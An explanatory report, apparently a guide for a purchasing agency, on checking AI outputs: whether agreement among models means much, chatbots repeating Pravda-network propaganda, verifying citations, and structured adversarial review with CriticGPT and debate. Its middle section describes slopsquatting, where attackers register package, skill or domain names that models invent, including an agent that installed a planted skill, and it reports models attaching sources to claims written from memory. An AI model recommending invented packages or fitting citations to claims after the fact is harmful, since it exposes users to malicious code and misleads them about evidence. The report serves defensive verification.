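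Agreement is not necessarily more trustworthy on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. When models all fail on an open question, they can still give different wrong answers, and the disagreement will alert the user. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how often every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer. This almost never happened on competition mathematics, because the wrong answers were scattered, but it happened on 3 per cent of questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice test. On a yes/no question, models that are all wrong necessarily agree. The official would therefore learn more by asking several models to list the supplier's late deliveries than by asking them whether to suspend the supplier.

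### Chatbots that read the same websites

Models that differ completely in design and training can still share an error if they draw on the same false text. One source of such text is the Pravda network, a large group of automated websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories 33 per cent of the time. When it asked ten chatbots why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six presented the ban as fact, according to a report carried by Nukta. Ukraine had not banned the platform, which had never launched there.

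If the official had picked three of those ten chatbots at random, all three would have repeated the story in one case out of six, and none would have repeated it in one case out of thirty. In the remaining four-fifths of cases, the chatbots would have disagreed, which would have given the official a warning. On this question, then, when all three chatbots agreed, they would have been wrong five times out of six.

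Later studies dispute how common the problem is. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported the false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution about the claim. Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that reputable news outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a "data void", a topic with few reliable sources, and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation.

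The most recent audits fall between these results, though each tested different claims. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that in 2026 the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots named the Pravda network as a source in only two of 30 queries. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers by five models about claims from another Russian propaganda outfit, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims and 52 per cent refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

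For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran to six popular chatbots with internet access in July 2026. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed that the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The other answers included both muddled responses and complete failures. Google objected that such queries are rare, and none of these audits measures how often chatbots err in ordinary use.

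For an official comparing answers, the causes of the errors matter more than the exact error rate. Asking the same chatbot again would have revealed little. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions, the verdicts of three of the four chatbots differed in only 3 to 4 per cent of cases, while Gemini's differed in 17 per cent. Asking a different chatbot would have helped more. In a NewsGuard audit from August 2025, reported by The Decoder, the rate of false claims ranged from 10 per cent for Claude to 57 per cent for Inflection's model. If both faced the same questions, their results must have differed on at least 47 per cent of them.

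Data voids are a bigger concern for the purchasing agency than Russian propaganda. A medium-sized glove manufacturer may have little written about it beyond its own press releases, and every chatbot that searches the web will find the same few pages. Unpublished research by the political scientist Morgan Wack, cited by NPR, found that AI tools are more often inaccurate when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. The agency's own files can also lead different models to the same wrong answer. If three models read the outdated register entry, all three will report that the certificate has lapsed.

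A second opinion is therefore more valuable when it rests on different evidence. *Unanimously Wrong* tested this by retrieving documents with evidence against each unanimous medical answer and asking the model to answer again. The majority answer changed in 14 to 27 per cent of the cases in which the unanimous answer had been wrong, and in only 3 to 6 per cent of those in which it had been right. Telling the model to argue against its answer without any documents changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Even with the documents, most of the wrong answers did not change, so this method can find some shared errors, but an unchanged answer may still be wrong.

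### What disagreement is still good for

Defenders of these methods can accept nearly all of this, because a check can be useful even if passing it proves little. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), which builds a system for combining several models' answers, states that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for correctness. But it also found that agreement gives some information about correctness, and more when the models come from different families. Gorbett and Jana recommend their method as a lightweight first screen for choosing which answers should get a more demanding check.

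The three-model example supports them. Suppose the official uses the first model's answer and treats any disagreement from the other two as a warning. With independent errors, disagreement flags 99 per cent of the first model's wrong answers and 19 per cent of its right ones. With the shared cause, it flags only 50 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones, so agreement is much less reassuring. The share of warnings that point to a real error hardly changes, falling from 37 to 35 per cent.

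When models disagree, it is therefore better to check the answer than to settle it by majority vote. In group A above, a majority vote would be wrong on 150 of the 1,000 questions, while each model alone is wrong on only 100. But the models disagree on every question that any of them gets wrong, so an official who investigated each disagreement could find all the errors. Chen also found that, across all 455 possible trios from a group of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard test, and 2 points less accurate on an easier one, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

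A much weaker second model will raise many false alarms, while one that closely resembles the first will miss the errors they share. Chen found some support for mixing models of similar quality. Three answers, each from a different model of roughly equal accuracy, beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points, though on another test the advantage was not statistically significant. The agency can test its own candidates by giving them a few hundred past questions whose answers it knows, then counting how often they disagree when the first model is wrong and how often they are all wrong.

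In the supplier briefing, a second model that read the same inspection report might well describe two rejected batches out of forty more mildly, and the official would go back to the report because of the difference. If a second model wrote its own briefing, it would be unlikely to invent an audit with the same title and reference number, so the audit would probably appear in only one briefing. Both models would repeat the outdated certificate entry. They might agree or disagree about next year's contract, but both would be reasoning from the same three late deliveries, so their agreement would add little to the case for suspension.

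## Does checking the cited sources catch the errors?

The supplier briefing cites a source for every factual statement, so the official can check the sources instead of asking another model. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader intends to do. Software often tests separately whether the source is about the right subject, which makes four tests. They are listed here from easiest to hardest to automate.

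| Test | What ordinary software can do | What takes a judge model or a person | Result for the supplier briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open the link or look up the title in a catalogue | Partial matches, and websites that block software | The invented audit fails |
| Relevance | Compare the words in the claim and the source | Recognising the same subject in different words | The real sources pass |
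| Support | Find a quotation or number in the text | Deciding whether the passage justifies the wording | The "collapse" of quality control fails |
| Reliability and independence | Check dates, retractions and ratings of the publisher | Deciding whether the publisher would know, and whether two sources share an origin | The outdated register entry fails |

### Links that lead nowhere

Software can easily check whether a link opens, but a link may fail either because the page has disappeared or because the model made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates the two cases using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The paper counts a failed link as stale if the archive has a copy of the page and as invented if it doesn't.

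They applied this method to ten models and research agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using a set of 100 research questions, and measured how many links failed for three newer models on questions from 32 academic and professional fields. The newer models produced 168,021 links. (The paper gives 53,090 links for the first sample, although its counts for the ten models add up to 23,269.)

Between 3 and 13 per cent of each of the ten models' links were probably invented. Counting links to real pages that no longer work, between 5 and 18 per cent failed. Google's deep research agent, which searches the web repeatedly before writing a long report, had the highest rates and gave the most links, 113 per question. For four of OpenAI's models, the archive had no copy of any failed link. For OpenAI's deep research agent, about two-thirds of the failed links had once led to real pages. The archive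 is incomplete, so some of the links counted as invented may have been real.

Rao and colleagues then turned the method into a small program and let three models use it to correct their own citations while answering 435 questions. By the paper's main count, the share of failed links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate breakdown of the final answers gives a worse result for GPT-5.1, with 0.6 per cent of its links dead and another 1.8 per cent probably invented.

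The program could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of the links, often because a website blocked automated visitors or required payment. When the team opened 600 unclassified links from earlier answers in a real browser, 11 per cent were dead. If that share also applies to GPT-5.1's final answers, about 2 per cent of its links were dead but undetected. The model also has to use the results, and GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

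Another drawback of letting a model repair its own citations is that it can replace a dead link with any live page that looks suitable. Rao and colleagues cite research by Wallat and others which found that for up to 57 per cent of the citations in search-based answers, the model had written the statement from memory and then attached a page that seemed to match. Such a page may still support the claim, but a working link is not evidence that it does.

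### Books and articles

The citation that Claude formatted for Anthropic's lawyers would have passed a link check, because only its title and authors were wrong. Catching such errors requires comparing the citation with a bibliographic record.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up each reference on the web and, if necessary, in scholarly databases. A language model then compares the title, authors, venue and other details with the records the system finds. The system labels a reference fake if no record exists or if the details don't match, allowing for some differences, such as abbreviated names. Shi and colleagues tested the system, several general-purpose models and the commercial checker GPTZero on references from real manuscripts and scholarly websites.

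| Checker | Fake references flagged (of 467) | Real references flagged (of 2,889) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's system | 444 | 149 | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 | 1,379 | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 | 412 | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 338 | 1,358 | 72% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 had raised no false alarms on another test set, where the team made the fakes by altering genuine references. It did far worse on real bibliographies, which suggests that results on tidy data are a poor guide to performance on references with abbreviations and missing details. Shi and colleagues also noticed that general-purpose models don't reliably search for a reference even when told to.

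The same team designed the test and the system that did best on it, so an outside trial would be useful. Where fake references are rare, most of the system's flags would be false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 references were fake, it would flag about 95 fake references and 510 real ones.

### The case for fixed rules

Some advocates of deterministic verifiers argue that language models should not be used for questions with exact answers, such as whether a title is in a catalogue or a quotation is in the cited document. When fixed rules give a wrong verdict, a developer can find the rule responsible, which is much harder with a judge model.

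The main objection is that fixed rules can miss many fabricated citations. One advocate reports a small simulation in which a verifier started every citation at 100 points and deducted points for age, a suspicious web domain or signs of a conspiracy theory. It rejected only 19 of the 52 fabricated citations (37 per cent), though it rejected none of the roughly 48 genuine ones. Fabricated health claims often passed because they triggered none of the rules.

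That verifier accepted every source it had no reason to reject. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, used fixed rules the other way round and required evidence that a source exists. They had four models without web access produce 17,443 academic references. Their software looked for each one in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two large databases of scholarly work, and scored the candidates it found:

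s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t, a and v measure how well the title, authors and venue match, from 0 to 1. The year score y is 1 for the same year, 0.5 for a difference of one year and 0 otherwise. A reference scoring at least 0.85 counts as existing, one below 0.60 counts as fabricated, and anything in between is unresolved.

A reference to a real article scores 0.925 and passes if its only error is a year that is off by one. If a model invents a title that is 80 per cent similar to a real article's, and gives the same year but entirely different authors and a different journal, the reference scores 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.63 and is unresolved.

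The software labelled between 36 and 61 per cent of the references as unresolved, depending on the model and the instructions. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand and found that 45 were fabricated. The software had labelled 29 of those as fabricated, 16 as unresolved and none as existing. An agency that accepted only references labelled "existing" would have stopped all 45, but also 6 of the 37 real references. The sample is small, but it suggests that the low detection rate in the simulation came from accepting sources by default, not from a general weakness of fixed rules.

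Someone has to check every unresolved citation by hand. Neither database is designed to list government audits, so a genuine audit of the glove factory could look just as doubtful as the invented one. The agency would need to search the audit office's own register or telephone the office.

Zhao and colleagues also found a reason not to rely on rules that check only a reference's form. When they asked for publications from a particular range of years, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that they could confirm fell from 38 to 12 per cent. Only 1.5 per cent of its references had a year outside the range, so a rule that checked the dates would have passed nearly all of them.

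### Working links, unsupported claims

A source can exist and be on topic without supporting the claim a model cites it for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving 130 research queries to 14 models with web search. Ordinary software split the resulting reports into sentences, matched each sentence with its links and fetched the pages. A judge model then decided whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

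| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of the linked pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77 per cent of claims were supported. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table, but a newer version is not necessarily better at citing, since Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor. An official who clicked a few links and saw pages about the right subject would have learned very little about whether the claims were correct.

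Cited pages also supported a smaller share of claims when models were allowed more searches. Onweller and colleagues ran two models with different limits on tool calls, the individual steps in which an agent searches or opens a page. The cited pages supported 79 per cent of GPT-5.4's claims with a limit of 2 calls, 46 per cent with a limit of 10, and 17 per cent with a limit of 150. The share for Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80 to 74 and then 58 per cent. At every limit, more than 92 per cent of each model's links worked and more than 92 per cent of the pages were relevant.

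Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, where a model combining facts from many pages is more likely to confuse them or cite the wrong page. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. For example, a model that has read more may write more detailed sentences, which are harder to support in full.

Several features of the method could make the models look worse than they are:

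- For the relevance test, the judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper does not mention such a limit for the support test. If there was one, the judge would have missed any evidence further down the page.
- When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding sentences that had no citation, although the model may have meant it only for the last one.
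- The judge compared each sentence with one source at a time, so a sentence that correctly combined facts from two pages could fail against both.

The paper calls its measure "factual accuracy", but a true statement with the wrong footnote fails the test. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined how much of the problem comes from wrong footnotes on true statements. They studied three open-source deep research systems, in which some models search and take notes and another, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. For a sample of sentences, they compared what each model wrote with the material it had received.

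In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 85 per cent of the errors in the final reports arose when the orchestrator wrote the reports. About 31 per cent of these errors were statements that the orchestrator's material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, in which it used information that had no citation, dropped the citation, or gave only some of the sources needed. A claim that lacks support in the cited sources may therefore be true, and a reviewer should look for another source before deleting it.

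Hirsch and colleagues' results also fit the overload explanation. Between 1 and 15 per cent of the sampled passages had errors when the systems summarised or quoted one document at a time, compared with 62 per cent when AI-Q summarised all the documents from a search together. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and giving it original excerpts instead of another model's notes, raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

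The judge model is also a source of error, since it matched the final human label on only 76 per cent of 50 test sentences. The human labellers sometimes disagreed too, and a third person settled those cases.

### Evidence from medicine

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 common medical questions and compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

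Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers. If they were spread at random and each answer had only three statements, about a third of the answers would be fully supported, but more than half were. So a reviewer who finds one unsupported citation has good reason to check the others in the same answer.

These models are old, but the judge was reasonably well tested. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), it agreed with a consensus of three physicians 88 per cent of the time. The models in that version gave valid links only 40 to 70 per cent of the time without web access. GPT-4 with web search did not have that problem, but nearly half of its answers still contained statements that the references did not support.

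*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* examined errors more like the one about the supplier's inspection report. Researchers had a GPT model and a Gemini model draft updates to a guideline on a type of lymphoma, then reviewed the drafts by hand. The GPT model invented 12 studies and took the wrong data from real studies 15 times. Both models overstated evidence, often calling a treatment's modest effects "practice-changing".

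A catalogue lookup would catch the invented studies, and searching the cited paper for each number would catch some of the wrong data. Detecting overstatement takes judgement, because the study is real and every number in the sentence may be correct. Like "collapsed" in the supplier briefing, "practice-changing" has no agreed threshold that software could apply.

A judge model can still help the official make that decision. For each claim in the briefing, the agency's software could retrieve the cited passage and ask the model whether it supports the wording. A competent judge should object if the briefing says "quality control had collapsed" and the source says "two of forty batches rejected, replacements accepted". The official can then read two short passages instead of the whole report. Checking every citation this way need not be too expensive. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026)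 notes that small models trained for this task match large judges at a fraction of the cost. The agency should still test its judge on cases with known answers, since a judge can make the same errors as the model it checks.

### Sources that somebody creates to order

Reliability is harder to test, and automated methods usually rate the publisher instead of the individual document. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a method that uses fact-checking databases and media credibility ratings to check whether a chatbot's statements rest on credible sources. Such ratings help little with a glove manufacturer's website. Independence is even harder to test, because two trade magazines can publish the same press release under different headlines, and software that counts web addresses will count two sources.

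Someone can also notice that a model tends to invent a particular source and then create it. The best evidence comes from software, where programmers install packages of code by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can register most unused names, and models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers one of those names, a programmer who follows the model's advice may install the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this "slopsquatting" in April 2025, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*.

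The attack is practical because models repeat the package names they invent. Root.cz describes a test of 16 older models in which 43 per cent of the invented names came back every time the researchers repeated the question. The security researcher Bar Lanyado registered one such name, huggingface-cli, for an empty package and recorded over 30,000 downloads in three months. Another invented name, react-codeshift, seems to be a blend of two real packages. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) reports that it had spread to 237 GitHub repositories before a researcher registered it to keep attackers from doing so, and that people or programs then downloaded it.

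*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives more recent figures for five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Across 199,840 answers, 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of package mentions, depending on the model, were invented names. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so asking a second model would not reliably have exposed those names. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, somebody registered 25 within about six months, at least one of them with malicious code. Defenders also reserve names, and Churilov did not inspect most of the packages, so the number of attacks is unknown. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malicious packages that the registries had since removed.

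An existence check can also flag real names as invented, as happened in earlier versions of Churilov's study. Those versions used lists of package names from 2025, so they counted some newer packages as invented. They also mistook some correct Python module names for wrong package names. After Churilov fixed these errors and looked up each name in the live registries, the measured rates of invented packages fell by about a fifth.

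Checking that a package name exists in the registry won't catch a name that an attacker has already registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested a classifier that flags suspicious package recommendations. About half of its 179 flags were for names that didn't exist. The rest were for names already on PyPI, which the paper describes as squats or low-quality lookalikes. An existence check alone would have passed all of these. The classifier relied on details such as suspicious metadata, and some of the packages it flagged may be legitimate.

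Models invent other kinds of addresses too:

- *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) studied "skills", add-on instructions for agents. Registering the 500 most useful invented names would cover 57 per cent of the invented recommendations in its experiment. The researchers published a harmless skill under one such name, and an agent that they told to install its own recommendation found and installed it.
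- *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models gave the wrong owner for 92 per cent of recently popular code repositories, and that outsiders could register some of the resulting addresses.
- Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* covers web addresses. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked two small models 685,339 questions about 913 brands. It found 13,229 malicious links in the answers and about 250,000 invented domains that nobody had registered.

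Unit 42 wrote its questions to provoke invented links, and its parent company sells protection against them, so the counts do not show how often ordinary users receive such links. But its explanation of why reputation checks fail is convincing. A newly registered domain has no history of abuse, so it won't be on any blocklist.

The same method could deceive the purchasing agency without any malicious code. Suppose models tend to invent the same web address for a register of glove certificates. A dishonest supplier could register that address and publish a page there stating that its certificate is valid. The link would work, the page would be relevant, and the text would support the claim. To catch this, the official should look for the certificate on the certification body's known website instead of following the model's link. Software can enforce this by accepting certificates only from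 registers on an approved list.

### Errors that leave the citations intact

Checking each citation misses sentences that have none. Hirsch and colleagues therefore had a model first decide whether each sentence needed a citation. The agency could more simply reject any briefing that contains an uncited factual sentence, although this may lead the model to attach sources after writing the claims.

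Omissions are harder to catch. If the briefing left out the supplier's on-time deliveries, its citations for the late ones would still pass every test. The official could find the omission by reading the whole delivery record, or by asking a model to list what is in the record but not in the briefing. Neither method would reveal a favourable inspection report that the search tool never retrieved.

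An accurate quotation can also repeat an error in its source. The claim about the lapsed certificate passes the support test because it matches the agency's outdated entry. Only a reliability test that checks the entry against the live register would catch the error.

The forecast that the supplier will fail next year's contract poses a different problem. The three late deliveries are in the delivery record, but the forecast is not. A strict support test would flag the forecast, but it would also flag every sound recommendation that goes beyond its sources, as the official wants recommendations to do. A looser test would pass the forecast because the facts behind it are correct. Neither test checks whether those facts are a good reason to expect failure.

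## What does an adversarial review of an output add?

The briefing's prediction that the supplier will fail to meet next year's contract is based on three late deliveries out of sixty. Before acting on this prediction, the official can ask someone to argue against it.

Adversarial review of an output is usually called red-teaming, but the same name is used for testing a system before release. In that kind of testing, a developer may invite people to attack the system with many kinds of request, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. This produces a failure rate and a list of weaknesses to repair. A review of an output examines one briefing, which somebody then decides to use, correct or discard. The review is still needed when the system has tested well, because even if a model gives sound advice 95 times in 100, the briefing in front of an official may be unsound.

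### Questions with no answer to look up

Pfaff borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data or computing power often brings people closer to it. A mystery has no objectively correct solution. Checking whether the supplier's certificate is valid is a puzzle, while deciding whether to suspend the supplier is closer to a mystery. Pfaff argues that the usual grounds for trusting a system, such as its data quality and validation scores, help least with plans, predictions and assessments of an enemy's intent. Commanders should treat such outputs as hypotheses, look for the most plausible one, and revise it as events unfold.

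The forecast about the supplier falls somewhere between the two, because it can be checked against what happens, but only after the decision. Until then, a reviewer can only challenge its basis.

### How to attack a forecast

A reviewer could take the supplier forecast through six steps.

1. Fix the claim. "Will fail next year's contract" is too vague to attack. Suppose the contract allows up to six late deliveries out of sixty. The claim then becomes "more than six deliveries will be late", and the model or its user should attach a probability to it.
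2. List the assumptions. The forecast assumes that whatever delayed the three deliveries will happen again, and that it will happen more often.
3. Make the strongest contrary case. If each delivery still has a 5 per cent chance of being late, independently of the others, the chance of more than six late deliveries is only about 3 per cent. If the chance for each delivery doubles to 10 per cent, it rises to about 39 per cent. The forecast therefore needs evidence that the supplier is getting worse, and the briefing offers none.
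4. Look for missing evidence. The reviewer would want the dates and causes of the three delays, the record of other glove suppliers, and any news of the supplier taking on more customers than it can serve.
5. Record each objection and its answer. If all three delays turn out to have happened in the last two months, that partly answers the objection in step 3. An objection that nobody can answer goes to the official along with the briefing.
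6. Decide who may stop the output, preferably before the review starts. An official in a hurry can ignore a reviewer who may only advise. A reviewer with a veto can hold up a hospital's gloves over a bad objection. The agency could let an unanswered objection block the briefing until a named official overrules it in writing.

The reviewer should also ask about alternatives to the recommended suspension. The agency could order some of its gloves from a second firm or add a penalty for late delivery, but officials wouldn't see either option in a briefing that covers only suspension.

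### Assigned and sincere dissent

People used adversarial review on each other long before they used it on AI systems. In devil's advocacy, a group assigns one member to attack its preferred option. In dialectical inquiry, two sides argue for plans built on opposing assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in earlier research, groups performed better with either technique than when they relied on expert advice without conflict.

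Much of the later research uses a task called a hidden profile. Each member of a group knows something the others don't, and the group can identify the best option only by combining what its members know. In Garold Stasser and William Titus's original 1985 experiment, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, and only 18 per cent did when the information was divided. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on such a task than groups that discussed it freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

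A dissenter can be useful even when wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all first favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that began in disagreement chose the best one significantly more often, even when all their members favoured wrong candidates, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. They did better still when one member favoured the best candidate from the start.

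Assigned disagreement seems to be weaker than sincere disagreement. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only information that supported their favourite option. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned position, one whose opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere minority led to more and better solutions than all three. This may be because people facing a devil's advocate mostly think up further arguments for what they already believe, as an earlier study had suggested.

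Real disagreement and devil's advocacy can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups made a series of decisions about dividing money between two alternatives. They persisted less with losing choices when their members disagreed at the outset and one member also played devil's advocate.

Outside the laboratory, the benefits are less clear. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a review, cites meta-analyses that found only a weak overall link between disagreement about a task and team performance. The benefits appeared mostly when the disagreement didn't become personal and when researchers measured the quality of a specific decision instead of the team's general output. A one-off review of a briefing fits both conditions.

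An agency that wants sincere dissent could ask several colleagues to estimate the supplier's chance of failure before they see the briefing, and then give the review to whoever disagrees most with the briefing.

### A structured technique that did not help

Intelligence agencies have turned adversarial thinking into written procedures. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, the US Congress required intelligence analysts to use "structured analytic techniques". One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count towards the total, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.

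Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, point out that a hypothesis with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 ranks below one with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, because even strong support doesn't count toward the ranking.

Researchers tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. A randomly chosen half had just trained in ACH and had to use it, while the others could work as they liked. All the analysts read about a detained man in an invented region and estimated the probability that he belonged to each of four tribes. They knew each tribe's size and how common each of 12 characteristics was in it. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities as 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

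The ACH group's probability estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the group without ACH. The difference of 0.43 standard deviations was not statistically significant. ACH did help analysts judge which characteristics were informative. The ACH group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 in the other group, but this didn't make their estimates more accurate.

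The experiment is a fairly weak test, though. An analyst who gave each tribe 25 per cent would have been off by only 13.5 points, so both groups did badly, which makes it harder to detect a real difference between them. The analysts without ACH were also told to consider every hypothesis and explain why they rejected the alternatives, which is already a mild form of adversarial review. And the evidence was unrealistically reliable, since the detained man had supposedly taken a truth serum. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that earlier evaluations of ACH had all treated the evidence as perfectly accurate.

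Better evidence is scarce. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, say little is known about how intelligence agencies apply structured techniques or whether the techniques work. A 2017 review had called the evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) highly credible, but Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the studies were small, often lacked a proper control group and seldom measured accuracy.

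Simple arithmetic helped the analysts much more. Their probabilities for the four tribes added up to 154 per cent on average without ACH and 177 per cent with it. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100 per cent reduced the average error by 35 per cent, and then averaging across all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent. Averaging also improves random numbers by pulling them towards the middle, so part of that gain doesn't come from the analysts' knowledge. For forecasts, a deterministic check is worth running before any adversarial review. If the supplier briefing gave separate probabilities for success, partial failure and complete failure, software could check whether they add up to 100 per cent.

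### Models as critics

A model can write objections in seconds, but many of them may be spurious. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find faults in computer code. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

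The team also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In the other 76 per cent, the criticism was wrong or didn't matter much. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. That comparison overstates the benefit of the critiques a little, because CriticGPT had selected the answers that were reviewed with them. McAleese and colleagues did not measure whether catching more bugs led to better models.

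An untrained critic can be much worse. *CriticAL* (2024) added two irrelevant variables with plausible names, "county" and "soil", to a data set and asked a language model to find discrepancies between the data and a statistical model's predictions. The language model consistently reported problems that did not exist.

More recent critics can improve a verdict under some conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), strong models solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judged whether the answers were right. In the comparison condition, the model that wrote the answer defended it without an opponent. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic led judges to endorse 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, while they rejected right ones at about the same rate. In the other two pairings,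 the critic made no measurable difference.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by working through a proposed counterexample. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without testing it. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, so the extra rounds of rebuttal were not worth running. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues describe this pattern as a hypothesis. They also used tasks that software can mark, so it is uncertain whether the result extends to forecasts.

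Their critic was free to agree with the answer, which makes it more like a sincere dissenter than a devil's advocate and makes its objections more informative. If the agency tells a model to attack every briefing, it will always get an attack, and the official learns nothing from the fact that the model objected. If the model may also reply that it found no serious fault, an objection is itself a warning. The critic should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the briefing, since models often share mistakes.

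### A lone critic or a debate

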